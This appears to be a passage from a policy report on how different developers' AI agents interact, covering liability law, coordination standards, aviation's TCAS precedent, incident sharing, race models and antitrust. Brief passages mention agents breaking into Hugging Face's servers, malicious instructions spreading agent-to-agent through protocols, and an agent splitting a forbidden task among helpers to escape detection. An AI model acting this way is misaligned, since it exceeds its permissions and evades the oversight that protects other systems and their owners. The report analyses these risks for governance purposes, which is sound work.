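Under the directive, only people can claim, not companies, and only for death, injury, damage to property that isn't used only for work, or loss of personal data files. Purely financial losses don't count, which excludes most of the interactions researchers have documented. Investors lost money in the flash crash and drivers in Germany paid more for petrol, but nobody's property was damaged. Hugging Face is a company, so it couldn't use the directive against OpenAI even if the break-in had happened after the new rules took effect.

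Such cases fall under other laws, mostly national ones. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to address gaps in ordinary liability rules but withdrew it in 2025, as Micallef Grimaud (2026) explains in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*.

National governments must also write the new directive into their own law by 9 December 2026, and many were late. With less than four months to go, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with draft laws. Ireland had still not published a draft on 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). In the UK, the Law Commission has also proposed treating software and AI as products. Its final report is not expected until late 2027, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become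 A "Product"* (2026).

### Open questions about AI agents

No court had applied the directive to AI agents by early December 2026, and several of its terms fit them poorly. A person who buys a heating agent and a window agent clearly uses them together, but it is much less clear that anybody "uses together" two strangers' agents that meet on a public website. Under the preamble, a maker doesn't consent to a connection just by making it technically possible or failing to forbid it. A developer whose agent accepts messages from anyone is therefore not responsible for every sender's agent as if it were a component of the developer's own product. A court might still decide that the developer should have foreseen what such messages would do.

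Liability also depends on when the defect arose. A maker can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale, but not if the defect comes from software still under its control. Developers usually keep that control because they can update their agents at any time. Suppose an agent is safe in January, and in June another company releases an agent that reliably causes it to delete its users' files. The first developer may have to notice this and issue an update, though the directive doesn't settle how closely it must follow other companies' releases.

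Makers also have a defence if the scientific knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, whatever the maker knew, so a developer gains nothing by choosing not to look. This is an improvement on negligence rules, which can discourage companies from looking. Delaney and colleagues warn, about a different kind of safety research, that a company is more likely to lose a negligence case if it demonstrably knows its product might be unsafe. Courts may have to decide whether anyone could have discovered a dangerous interaction with a system that another company was still keeping secret, except in countries that exclude the defence, such as Finland.

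Groups A and B would probably face very different liability under the directive. Group A sells a service that can acquire new abilities, and under the preamble, a maker that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Group B published an algorithm as open source. The directive does not apply to free software supplied outside a commercial activity, and the preamble also excludes "mere source code". If somebody were hurt, Group A might have to pay all the compensation, which gives it a reason to restrict what its system can take in. The directive would give Group B no reason to find out what its algorithm might complete.

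## How could coordination between developers be organised?

Developers could coordinate while they are still building their systems, whereas liability law deals with them one at a time and usually after the harm has happened. Torges describes two ways to coordinate. Developers can build separate systems and agree to give them compatible features, or they can build one system together.

Torges argues that developers should settle the matter themselves rather than leave it to their systems, partly because developers know less. Suppose again that two companies need a common standard, X or Y, and that the company favoured by the chosen standard will get 3 and the other 2. A far-sighted AI system could work out which standard favours its own company and hold out for it. If the companies choose years in advance and neither can tell which standard will favour it, each expects about 2.5 from either.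 Neither has a reason to hold out, and both know they will get nothing if they fail to agree. By the same reasoning, agreement gets harder the longer they wait, because they learn what each option is worth to them.

### Separate systems or one joint system

An agreement on compatible features needs little enforcement. Once both companies have adopted X, the one that would have preferred Y still gets 2. It would get nothing if it switched alone, so nobody has to inspect its systems or threaten it with penalties.

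This works for conventions, but developers can gain by breaking many other useful agreements. A developer might skip its share of agreed interaction tests, or let its agents quietly draw more than their agreed share of water from a reservoir, so these agreements need monitoring. Even a convention can break by accident, because a developer that retrains its system may change how the system bargains and not notice until the system meets another developer's.

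A joint system removes bargaining between AI systems, provided that every relevant developer takes part. Torges also thinks that partners would find it much harder to back out and would have no reason to race one another. They would still have to decide whose goals the system pursues when their goals conflict, and how much of it each partner owns. People would negotiate these disputes in a boardroom, where they can take their time and a deadlock delays a project instead of starting a war. However, a partner that gains control of the board also controls the only system, and a flaw in that system affects everybody at once.

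Torges compares the costs of finding partners, negotiating and running the arrangement for both compatible features and a joint system. Finding partners takes little effort either way, since the leading developers know one another. Negotiation could be difficult in both cases, over technical standards for compatible features and over the structure of the institution for a joint system. The options differ most in the cost of running the arrangement, which is small for compatible features and large for a joint system, because two organisations have to learn to work as one. The joint system's running cost also rises faster as more developers join.

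Torges knows of no case in which organisations merged, or built one system instead of several, to solve a coordination problem. The partners behind Concorde, the International Space Station and the physics laboratory CERN mainly wanted to share costs or skills. Torges tends to think that a joint system would be better for the world, especially in a close race, but expects developers to prefer separate systems with compatible features unless there are only a few developers and they care a great deal about the stakes.

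A joint system looks less attractive because it would leave some developers out. If the leading companies merged their projects, Group B could still publish its algorithm, and the merged system could still pick it up. Compatible bargaining rules wouldn't help either, because an algorithm doesn't bargain. Torges's two options address systems that fail to cooperate, so developers need other arrangements to prevent the other harms that systems cause together.

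### Features that developers could agree on

Since a system's rules for accepting a bargain may be only implicit, Torges suggests that developers agree on things that shape the rules, such as the rewards and surroundings in which the systems train. Torges gives four more specific examples:

- *A shared measure of a good outcome*, such as the total of everyone's gains, together with a policy for recognising and punishing cheating.
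- *A procedure for high-stakes negotiations.* Each system reports how it sees the situation, an agreed method combines the reports into one description, and an agreed rule picks the outcome.
- *Common instructions for human trainers*, so that the people who approve or reject a system's behaviour in bargaining exercises apply the same standards at every company.
- *Written guidelines for the systems themselves*, if developers use ordinary language to constrain how their systems behave.

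The first would have helped Stastny's coin-collecting agents, which followed different norms of fairness. The second also deals with systems that start from different beliefs, but it gives each system a reason to exaggerate in its report. The written guidelines are probably the easiest to adopt now, because developers already steer their models with long written instructions.

Developers can agree on such things only if somebody brings them together, and Torges suggests that standards bodies such as the IEEE and ISO could. If developers don't take the problem seriously enough to negotiate, they could still enter their systems in joint tournaments before release and fix whatever goes wrong. A regulator could also require developers to test each new system against those already in use. Later developers would then adjust to the first one, much as newcomers to a country drive on the same side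 as everyone else. Torges warns that this could make races worse, because whoever releases first chooses the convention.

### How aircraft agree on who climbs

Aviation has used compatible features for decades. When two aircraft are on a collision course, one needs to climb and the other to descend, and the pilots have no time to discuss which does which. Being similar doesn't help the aircraft choose differently, just as it didn't help the two Waymo cars at the narrow passage.

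Airliners solve this with the Traffic Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS. The unit on each aircraft exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates the time until they are closest. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study by the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains that above 20,000 feet the unit warns the pilots of traffic when less than 48 seconds remain, and tells them to climb or descend at 35 seconds. Two jets approaching each other at 710 knots are about seven nautical miles apart at that point.

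The two units choose opposite manoeuvres as follows:

1. The first unit to detect the danger works out whether climbing or descending would leave more vertical distance between the aircraft, and chooses that.
2. It sends its choice to the other aircraft once a second, in the form of a restriction. If it is going to climb, it tells the other unit to choose only among downward manoeuvres.
3. The other unit checks for such a message before it chooses, and takes the opposite direction.
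4. If both units choose at the same moment and pick the same direction, the aircraft with the higher identification number switches.

The rule is arbitrary, since the identification number has nothing to do with flying, but it works because every unit follows it and no two aircraft should have the same number. Makers build their units to a common technical standard, so a unit can rely on this behaviour from a competitor's product it has never encountered.

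### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, the TCAS collision-avoidance units on two aircraft advised opposite manoeuvres, as they should, but the aircraft still collided. German accident investigators found no sign of a malfunction in either unit, and both were of the same make (BFU, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, 2004).

A Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo plane flying to Brussels were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, on Lake Constance. One controller in Zurich was handling both, along with a late arrival at a second workstation. Maintenance work had disabled his telephone lines and the visual collision alert on his radar screen. Forty-three seconds before the collision, he told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system, issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb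 and the Boeing to descend. A copilot on the Tupolev pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb, but the pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The Boeing's pilot followed TCAS. Both aircraft descended and collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

The two airlines had trained their crews differently. The Tupolev's manual treated the controller's instructions as the most important protection against collisions and TCAS as an additional aid, although another passage prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction. The equipment maker's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which could suggest that the controller had priority. The Boeing's operator had based its manual on American guidance that clearly told pilots to follow TCAS.

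| | Boeing follows TCAS and descends | Boeing waits for the controller and stays level |
|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev follows TCAS and climbs** | Safe | Tupolev probably passes above |
| **Tupolev follows the controller and descends** | Collision | Tupolev passes about 1,100 feet below |

Only one of the four combinations was deadly, and it was the one that occurred. The aircraft would have stayed apart if both crews had put the controller first, even though investigators later rejected that rule. An airline that tested its crews only against other crews with the same training might never have discovered the problem.

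In October 2002, the BFU recommended that pilots be required to follow TCAS even when a controller tells them to do the opposite. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body that sets worldwide aviation rules, adopted clearer rules on following TCAS in March 2003, which took effect that November. Engineers later made the system less dependent on every crew following its instructions. A software version published in 2008 is better at recognising when two aircraft are both climbing or both descending because one crew is not following its instruction, and it can then reverse the instruction to the other crew.

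The fix came late, even though there had been a clear warning 17 months before the Überlingen collision. In January 2001, a Japanese controller confused two flights and told a Boeing 747 to descend. The crew obeyed him instead of following TCAS's instruction to climb, while a nearby DC-10 was descending as TCAS had instructed. The aircraft narrowly missed each other, but nine people on the 747 were seriously injured. According to the FAA, Japan's recommendations to ICAO, which stressed that crews must always follow TCAS, came out a few weeks after the Überlingen collision.

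Aviation had several advantages that AI developers lack. Neither crew stood to gain from a collision, a unit only has to choose between up and down, and ICAO could set one rule for the whole world. The precedent is therefore most useful for narrow encounters, such as two companies' delivery robots meeting in a corridor or two fleets of cars meeting at a bridge. It is less useful for two agents that want different terms in a contract they are negotiating.

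### Common protocols

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) recommends building shared systems around agents as well as improving the agents. It compares this to road safety, which relies on traffic lights and roundabouts in addition to driving lessons.

The most widely known shared systems are protocols, which define how programs exchange messages. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol in 2024, which gives agents a standard way to find and use the tools and data that other programs offer. Google introduced Agent2Agent in 2025 so that agents from different companies could describe their abilities to one another and exchange tasks and results. Both companies have since handed their protocols to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after shared software.

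These protocols are mainly meant to let different developers' systems interact. A fixed message format could have prevented the mix-up over coordinates in Davidson's mazes if it labelled the two numbers. It would not determine which of several fair agreements two agents should choose. It would also have made no difference to the two Amazon sellers, because their programs never sent each other messages.

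A common protocol can also add to the danger, because separate systems could combine through it into a harmful ability. Chan and colleagues warn that malicious instructions could spread from agent to agent through such protocols, as worms spread between computers. They also expect some companies to favour protocols that suit their own business. A company that earns its money from advertising, for instance, might prefer a protocol that makes it hard for agents to block advertisements.

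### Identifiers and records

Chan and colleagues propose that each running copy of an agent should have its own identifier, like an aircraft's registration number. Copies of one model can have different users, tools and memories, so little can be learned about a particular agent from its model's name. The identifier could link to information such as which tools the agent may use, how much a person supervises it, and who has checked this information.

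It could also link to a person or company responsible for the agent, as a number plate links a car to its owner. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and reveal it only under certain conditions, such as a criminal investigation. Chan and colleagues consider this privacy necessary in many cases, because losing anonymity can put people at risk and discourage whistleblowers.

Identifiers would have helped in Anthropic's codebase experiment, where the agents at first mistook one another's work for deliberate obstruction. If each code change had carried an identifier and the name of whoever requested it, the agents could have seen from the start that they were all doing legitimate work and brought in the people concerned, although their instructions would still have conflicted.

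An identifier could also connect pieces of work that look harmless separately. If an agent creates helpers and gives each of them part of a forbidden task, a shared record could link all the parts to that agent. Today's login tokens can't do this, because each one works with a single service. But if the helpers run on different companies' models, the companies have to pool their records before anyone can see the whole task.

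An attacker's agent is unlikely to show its real identifier when it breaks into a server, so identifiers work only where a service can turn away agents that don't have one. Certificates can fail too. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that often certified websites' privacy policies without checking them. Research from 2009 found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without.

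### Incident reports and the Frontier Model Forum

A developer often can't see the harm its agent does, because the harm appears in somebody else's system. If agent A passes a malicious instruction to agent B, A's developer may see only an ordinary message. Chan and colleagues therefore want affected agents and people to be able to file reports, and want a way to filter out false ones. They also suggest keeping reports confidential, as aviation does, so that companies don't hide incidents to protect their reputations.

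OpenAI and Hugging Face each had part of the evidence about the break-in of July 2026, but they did not compare findings until days after Hugging Face had made it public. A standing contact between them might have shortened the delay and allowed OpenAI to stop the agents sooner.

The main organisation for sharing this kind of information is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that leading AI companies support. Its materials distinguish incident reporting, in which a company informs an authority after the event, from incident response, in which the affected parties work together during the incident. The Hugging Face case needed incident response.

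All of the Forum's members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information voluntarily with one another. As Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* explains, it covers three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in models, such as "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards
- threats from people who try to manipulate models or gain unauthorised access to them
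- abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons

Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have shared all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks.

None of the three specifically covers what happens when different developers' systems interact, though some such cases would fit. For example, if a company found that its model could do something dangerous only with the help of a rival's model, it could report this as an ability of concern. A price spiral or a clash between two conventions would not fit, since it involves no attack, no flaw in either model and no dangerous ability.

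The agreement also covers only Forum members. In June 2026, the Forum's executive director listed six: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). A small team like Group B would not receive the shared information or be expected to contribute any. Even members may withhold information for legal reasons, including competition law, and the Frontier Model Forum (2026) calls for clearer protections for companies that share responsibly.

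### A confidential clearing house

Companies could also send sensitive information to a trusted intermediary instead of to one another. Suppose the two Amazon sellers had each given their pricing rule to a clearing house. The clearing house would have seen that the product of their multipliers was above 1, and warned both sellers that their prices would keep climbing. It could have done this without telling either seller the other's multiplier.

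For Groups A and B, the clearing house would need to know which ability Group A's system lacked and what Group B was about to publish. Even with that information, the arithmetic would not help, and somebody would have to recognise that Group B's algorithm supplies the missing ability. Group B would also have to submit its work before publishing it, which small open-source teams have little reason to do. A list of what each powerful system lacks would also be dangerous in the wrong hands.

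CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, reported in June that a US presidential order had told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with companies that volunteer. Despite its similar name, this clearinghouse has a narrower purpose, which is to find weaknesses in software and ways to fix them. That should make it harder for anyone's agents to break into other systems, but it doesn't cover how two companies' agents behave towards each other.

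### An outside assessor

Somebody needs to carry out Critch and Krueger's proposal to assess what publicly available algorithms and hardware could do in combination. An assessor could keep the watch list of missing abilities, check new releases against it and alert the developers involved. It could also test several companies' systems together before release, which no company can do on its own.

A government institute is the obvious candidate to organise coordination, because it may already have the developers' models. According to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*, these three companies agreed to give the US government early versions of their AI programs so that it could assess their capabilities and security before release. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation leads the work. Once it has the models, it could test them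 together in one simulated market or on one shared server. But GigaLaw describes the agreement as covering assessments of the programs themselves, like the institutes' earlier joint tests.

Outsiders had few ways to check whether the US government planned anything more. In September 2026, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and others asked President Trump in a letter to publish the voluntary framework under which the government reviews the most advanced systems.

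An assessor can be useful without the power to ban anything. The German investigators could only make recommendations after Überlingen, and within 14 months ICAO's new rules were in force. But an assessor that discovered two incompatible conventions among AI agents would have no equivalent of ICAO that it could ask to choose between them.

### Automatic halts

The owner of a market, network or server can stop everybody at once when it notices that something is far outside its normal range, as the exchange did when it paused trading for five seconds in the flash crash. This requires no agreement between developers, and the owner doesn't need to understand what has gone wrong.

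If Amazon had frozen any listing whose price reached ten times its usual level, a person could have looked at the listing before the price rose further. From a starting price of $100, the two sellers' programs would have reached that limit on about the tenth day, some six weeks before the price peaked.

An operator can stop agents without also stopping people only if it can tell them apart. Chan and colleagues suggest giving agents a separate channel into online services. If a malicious instruction started to spread among agents, the operator could close that channel and leave the one for people open. This would work only if agents used the separate channel, so services might offer them faster access there than on pages designed for people.

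Stopping doesn't repair damage already done. Exchanges cancelled many trades after the flash crash, and Chan and colleagues want similar ways to undo what agents do. They note that some actions can't be undone, such as an injury caused by a robot, and that developers and users may grow careless if someone else always undoes the damage.

Halts can be used when different developers' systems interact on a platform that someone owns. They don't help on the open internet, where nobody can stop every system, or against harm that builds gradually. Margins at German petrol stations, for example, rose too gradually to have set off an alarm.

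### The White House Accord

The most prominent agreement among AI companies in late 2026 is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, and "super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

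1. Controls inside the company monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company promised to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Each also promised to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a first review by its board committee by the same date. The promises are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

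All four layers concern one company's own models. The promise to stop models from breaking into other systems protects outsiders, and would have applied to the attack on Hugging Face, but a company can fulfil it without knowing anything about another developer's agents. An auditor hired by several companies might learn about more than one developer's models. But according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not provide for a common auditor or a single method of testing, and an auditor would normally need its clients' permission to compare what it learned from them.

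The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices for AI safety. These meetings are the only joint activity in the accord and the natural place for the companies to discuss how their agents should interact. They could start with small questions like those TCAS resolves, such as which of two agents gives way when both try to change the same file. Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Frontier Model Forum but did not sign the accord, so the companies would need another way to include them.

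## Could sharing information between developers make matters worse?

Companies that meet to develop safety standards also find out how far their rivals have got. A company that learns a competitor is close behind may cut back on safety to stay ahead. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used a simple model to work out when this would happen.

### A race between two teams

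Each team has a fixed capability, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the higher score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster for everyone.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 in a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" towards its rival if the rival's AI works. At an enmity of 1, a team considers the rival's success as bad as a disaster.

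Suppose there are two teams, µ is 2 and enmity is 1. The safety they choose depends on what they know:

- *Neither team knows any capabilities, even its own.* If both choose full safety, each wins half the time. A team that lowered its safety by 0.01 would win about 0.5 percentage points more often. But in the half of cases it would have won anyway, its AI would now have a 1% chance of causing a disaster. The gain and the loss cancel out, so neither team has a reason to cut corners.
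- *Each team knows only its own capability.* Suppose the rival sets its safety at half its capability. Its score is the other half, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A team with capability *x* and safety *s* then wins with probability *x* − *s*, and its AI works with probability *s*. The product *s*(*x* − *s*) is highest when *s* is *x*/2, so the best reply to a rival that halves is to halve too.
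- *Both teams know both capabilities.* The weaker team gets nothing unless it wins, so it will go down to zero safety if it has to. To stay ahead, the leader can't afford more safety than the size of its lead.

| Capabilities of the two teams | Risk of disaster if each knows only its own | Risk of disaster if both know both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 and 0.4 | 20% | 0% |
| 1.6 and 1.4 | 20% | 80% |

A leader that learns its rival is far behind can be more cautious, but if it learns the rival is close behind, it drops almost all its precautions. Averaged over all possible capabilities, the risk is zero if neither team knows either team's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both.

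Armstrong and colleagues summarise their result as more knowledge bringing more danger, but they also discuss an exception in their formulas, where knowing both teams' capabilities is safer than knowing only one's own. If µ and enmity are both 0.5, the risk is 50% when teams know neither capability, 78% when each knows only its own, and 67% when they know both. Teams that know only their own capability gamble when it is low, and with so small a µ it is always low. A team that doesn't much mind losing is also less inclined to compete with a team it knows is ahead.

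### What happens when luck matters

In this model the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. They had countries and dangerous military technologies in mind, but the mathematics is the same. A team's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead))

where the lead is the difference between the two scores and *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if *m* is 1, 77% if it is 6 and 98% if it is 20. When *m* is low, cutting corners adds to the danger and hardly improves a team's chances, so teams mostly don't do it.

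Emery-Xu and colleagues found that openness, where both sides know both capabilities, is riskier than secrecy only if the race is highly decisive. In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and a µ of 1.44, openness is safer until decisiveness (*m*) reaches about 6.

The two papers disagree less than their summaries suggest. Whether openness helps depends on how much a small lead matters, how bad it is to lose, and how much the teams' abilities vary. Nobody has measured these for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be decisive when a technology is an iteration of an existing one, which fairly describes most new AI models. But several companies sell leading models at the same time, so coming second is not as bad as high enmity implies.

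Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their theory with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US believed it was far behind and rushed to build its own. By 1961 the US had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think credible information might have prevented this rush. But the launch of the Sputnik satellite, also in 1957, was a public demonstration by a rival only slightly ahead, and it made the US hurry.

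The researchers chose these cases to illustrate the model, so they don't test it. The missile case also fits the model awkwardly, because Khrushchev was lying more than keeping a secret. Still, it suggests that boasting about something nobody can check may be worse than saying nothing.

In an extension of the model, the loser's safety matters as well as the winner's. This is closer to the situation of AI developers, who all release systems whether or not they are ahead. Both teams take less care in this version, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. This happens regardless of what the teams know about each other.

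Even so, neither model includes the kind of harm that Groups A and B caused. In both models, a team can choose to make its AI completely safe, and nothing the other team builds can change that. The models give developers a reason to be careful about telling rivals how close they are to building powerful AI, but don't address whether developers should tell one another how their agents behave.

### Four kinds of information

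| What a developer could share | Example | Help in foreseeing interactions | Help to rivals or attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far ahead it is | Its next model will be ready in March | Little, beyond a warning that new abilities are coming | High |
| How a method works | A new training algorithm | Some, if an assessor can see what the method might complete | High |
| How its system behaves towards others | Its agent repeats a refused request 30 times a second | High | Usually low, but high in bargaining |
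| What went wrong | Its agent and another company's locked each other out of a server | High | Low after a fix, high before it |

The two Amazon sellers could have foreseen their price spiral just by telling each other how their programs set prices, without revealing any code or plans.

Information about how a system behaves can be sensitive too. Suppose a company's buying agent will pay up to €100 for a part that costs €60 to make. A seller's agent that knows this limit will ask for €100. The developer can avoid this by describing how its agent makes and answers offers while keeping each customer's limit private. It is harder to share information safely about pricing software. If two shops tell each other that their software matches every price cut within a minute, each can predict the other's response, so neither has much reason to cut its prices.

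Information about what developers do also helps keep agreements going. Dasdan recounts a standard result in game theory that repeated dealings can sustain cooperation if the parties are patient, expect the dealings to continue and can see what the others do. The five developers who agreed to run one interaction test each gained $20 million apiece. A developer that skips its test gains $24 million. If the others notice and stop testing, it gains an extra $4 million once but loses $20 million in every later round. If they can't see who tested, it can keep skipping.

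Unfortunately, Groups A and B needed the kinds of information that rivals want most. A list of the abilities Group A's system lacks would show rivals how far Group A has got, and Group B's unpublished algorithm is a method they could copy. That is a good reason to give such information to a confidential intermediary and share the rest more freely.

Sharing methods can still be worthwhile as part of a bargain. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the trailing party gives up one risky technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being first are high, the pact works only for some sizes of the gap between the two parties. Even sharing methods that make a technology safer may help less than hoped because, according to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, competitors can respond by taking greater risks.

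### The cryptography statement of December 2026

Reports of what went wrong are most dangerous before anyone has fixed the problem. Anthropic and OpenAI faced an extreme version of this in late 2026. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics behind the encryption that protects the internet. The companies described the findings in a joint statement on 5 December, saying that the weaknesses had always existed and were not an immediate threat to the public (ABC News, *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses*, 2026).

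*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the companies had told the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They told the public which newer encryption standards do not have the weaknesses and urged everyone to move to them. They also promised to move their own systems by mid-2027 and to add safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. The Hindustan Times article *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws* quotes them as saying they are "not publishing our methods or exact discovery timelines".

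In the table's terms, they shared what was wrong but withheld how the method works and how quickly each of them had reached it. Defenders can act on what was shared without learning how to carry out an attack. The decision also depended on how dangerous the information was. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had openly described attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher, neither of which affected any system in use.

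Partial disclosure did harm. Caputo and colleagues describe a week in which companies and officials sent mixed messages, and even security experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was. Cryptocurrency prices plunged. Someone who knows only that "some" encryption is weak can't easily tell whose encryption it is.

Secrecy may not last long either. Two companies found such weaknesses independently within months, so a third might too. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) mentions a New York Times report that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The companies answered that "slowing legitimate research" would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That seems right for adversaries with comparable models, but much less certain for those with weaker models.

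This case is a useful precedent because two fierce rivals agreed on what to say about a dangerous finding and what to leave out. However, no AI systems harmed anyone by interacting, and the publicly known coordination covers announcements, safeguards and upgrades.

### The cost of being alike

The weaknesses are serious because much of the internet relies on the same few mathematical problems. Common encryption lets strangers' computers communicate safely, but one discovery can make them all vulnerable. AI developers run the same risk when they adopt common standards, share components or copy one another's safety methods. If every company screens its agents' messages with the same filter, a trick that gets past it will work against every company.

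Suppose ten systems each have a 1% chance of failing on any given day. The table compares ten that fail independently with ten identical copies that always fail together.

| | Ten independent systems | Ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures a day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one fails | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that three or more fail | 0.01% | 1% |

The copies fail on fewer days than independent systems, but many more of them fail at once. Which is safer depends on the kind of harm. If each system controls a power station and the grid can cope with losing two stations, independent systems are about 90 times safer. If a single failure anywhere would be a catastrophe, such as the release of a deadly virus, the copies are safer because they fail on fewer days.

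Similar systems are also less likely to clash over conventions. Suppose each of the 45 pairs among ten independently built systems has a 0.1% chance of a clash on a given day, and making the systems identical removes these clashes. If a clash or a single failure costs $1 million, the ten different systems cost $145,000 a day on average, of which $45,000 comes from clashes. Ten identical copies fail together once in 100 days, so they are cheaper only if a joint failure costs less than $14.5 million. A joint failure would cost $10 million if the damage simply added up, but it could cost more than $14.5 million if, for example, a hospital's main system and all its backups stopped at once.

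Developers can share only part of their approach, such as the signals their agents exchange or a general training rule, and each write their own software. The Hanabi agents that Wolski and colleagues trained with different versions of the same method cooperated about as well as agents trained with one version. If only a tenth of each system's failures come from the part they share, all ten systems fail together on about 0.1% of days instead of 1%. That is still far more often than with fully independent systems, and a flaw in the shared rule affects everyone who follows it.

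It is also hard to know how alike two systems are. Anthropic's agents often made the same choice from countless options, though nobody had designed them to. Even human checks can lose their independence. Trivedi and colleagues imagine radiologists who work with an AI system for so long that they catch fewer of the errors it misses. Every scan would still have two readers, but they would increasingly make the same mistakes. This scenario is hypothetical, but a safety plan that relies on human review would need to rule it out.

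### What competition law allows

Competitors that coordinate may also break the law. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. Huamani (2026) reports for the Associated Press, in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, that the subscribers accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, which would make the subscriptions worth less.

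Most of the alleged coordination took place in public on a single day. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google responded that they agreed. The plaintiffs also point to a statement that senior employees of several AI companies signed in July, which mentioned "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

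These are only allegations, and executives can publicly like an idea without having made an agreement. But Amodei had anticipated the problem in the essay, where he asked the government to help companies talk to each other, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed federal safety rules but replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to start work (Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)).

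Each has a point, because the answer depends on what the companies discuss. In the US, competitors that agree on prices, on how much to produce or on who gets which customers normally break the law, whatever their reasons. Courts judge most other cooperation by its effects on competition, and joint research and open technical standards are usually allowed. EU law allows some agreements that restrict competition if customers share the benefits and the restriction goes no further than necessary. In 2014, US competition authorities said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust problems.

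Safety concerns do not automatically excuse agreements that limit competition, however. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work, but the court rejected the argument that competition itself was the harm. An agreement between AI developers to delay new models because racing is dangerous appears to rely on a very similar argument.

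Most of what developers would need to share about interactions carries less legal risk. They could exchange results of joint tests, report incidents, or agree on how two agents decide who edits a file first, while still competing on price, quality and release dates. Sharing future plans carries the most legal risk. It can also make a race more dangerous, and it helps least in predicting how agents will interact. Pricing agents are an exception, since shops that explain their pricing software to each other may be engaging in the very coordination the law is meant to prevent.

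Companies may still avoid harmless conversations if they are unsure which ones are allowed. Regulators could reassure them by publishing guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation they accept.

Guidance would help companies' lawyers approve a joint test, without the risk that a loosely worded exemption would protect a cartel. But it mainly covers what the regulators themselves will not challenge. It does not bind the courts or stop customers from suing, and customers filed the September lawsuit. The White House Accord is voluntary and does not change competition law either.
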